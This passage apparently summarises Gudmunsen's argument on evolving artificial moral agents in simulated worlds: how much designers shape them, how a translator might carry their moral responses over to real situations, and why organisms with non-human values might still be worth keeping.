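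Designers could improve the odds by imitating the environmental changes that human ancestors faced, or by giving organisms the ability to form mental representations from the start. They could also connect an evolved organism to a language model that puts its reactions into concepts. Gudmunsen thinks some of this help may be compatible with autonomy, but each addition gives the designers more influence. A language model would also bring in moral ideas from human writing, making it hard to tell which of the organism's moral ideas had evolved.

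The organisms would then face the problem of transfer again. An artificial chimpanzee might recognise the theft of a resource it had never seen, but only in its own world. Gudmunsen proposes isolating the parts of its program that respond to moral reasons and building a translator that converts real situations into terms these parts can process. The translator's designers would have to decide what counts as a resource, an owner or an injury in the simulated world. If they got this wrong, the organism could respond badly to the real situation even if it responded well to the translated one.

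Gudmunsen would value even a partial success, because evolved agents could offer a non-human view of ethics that people could use to check their own biases. Designers would then have to keep some organisms whose values differ from their own. Someone who wants a safe machine has good reason to discard all such organisms, but the machine's good behaviour would then depend on human moral judgment as well as on evolution.
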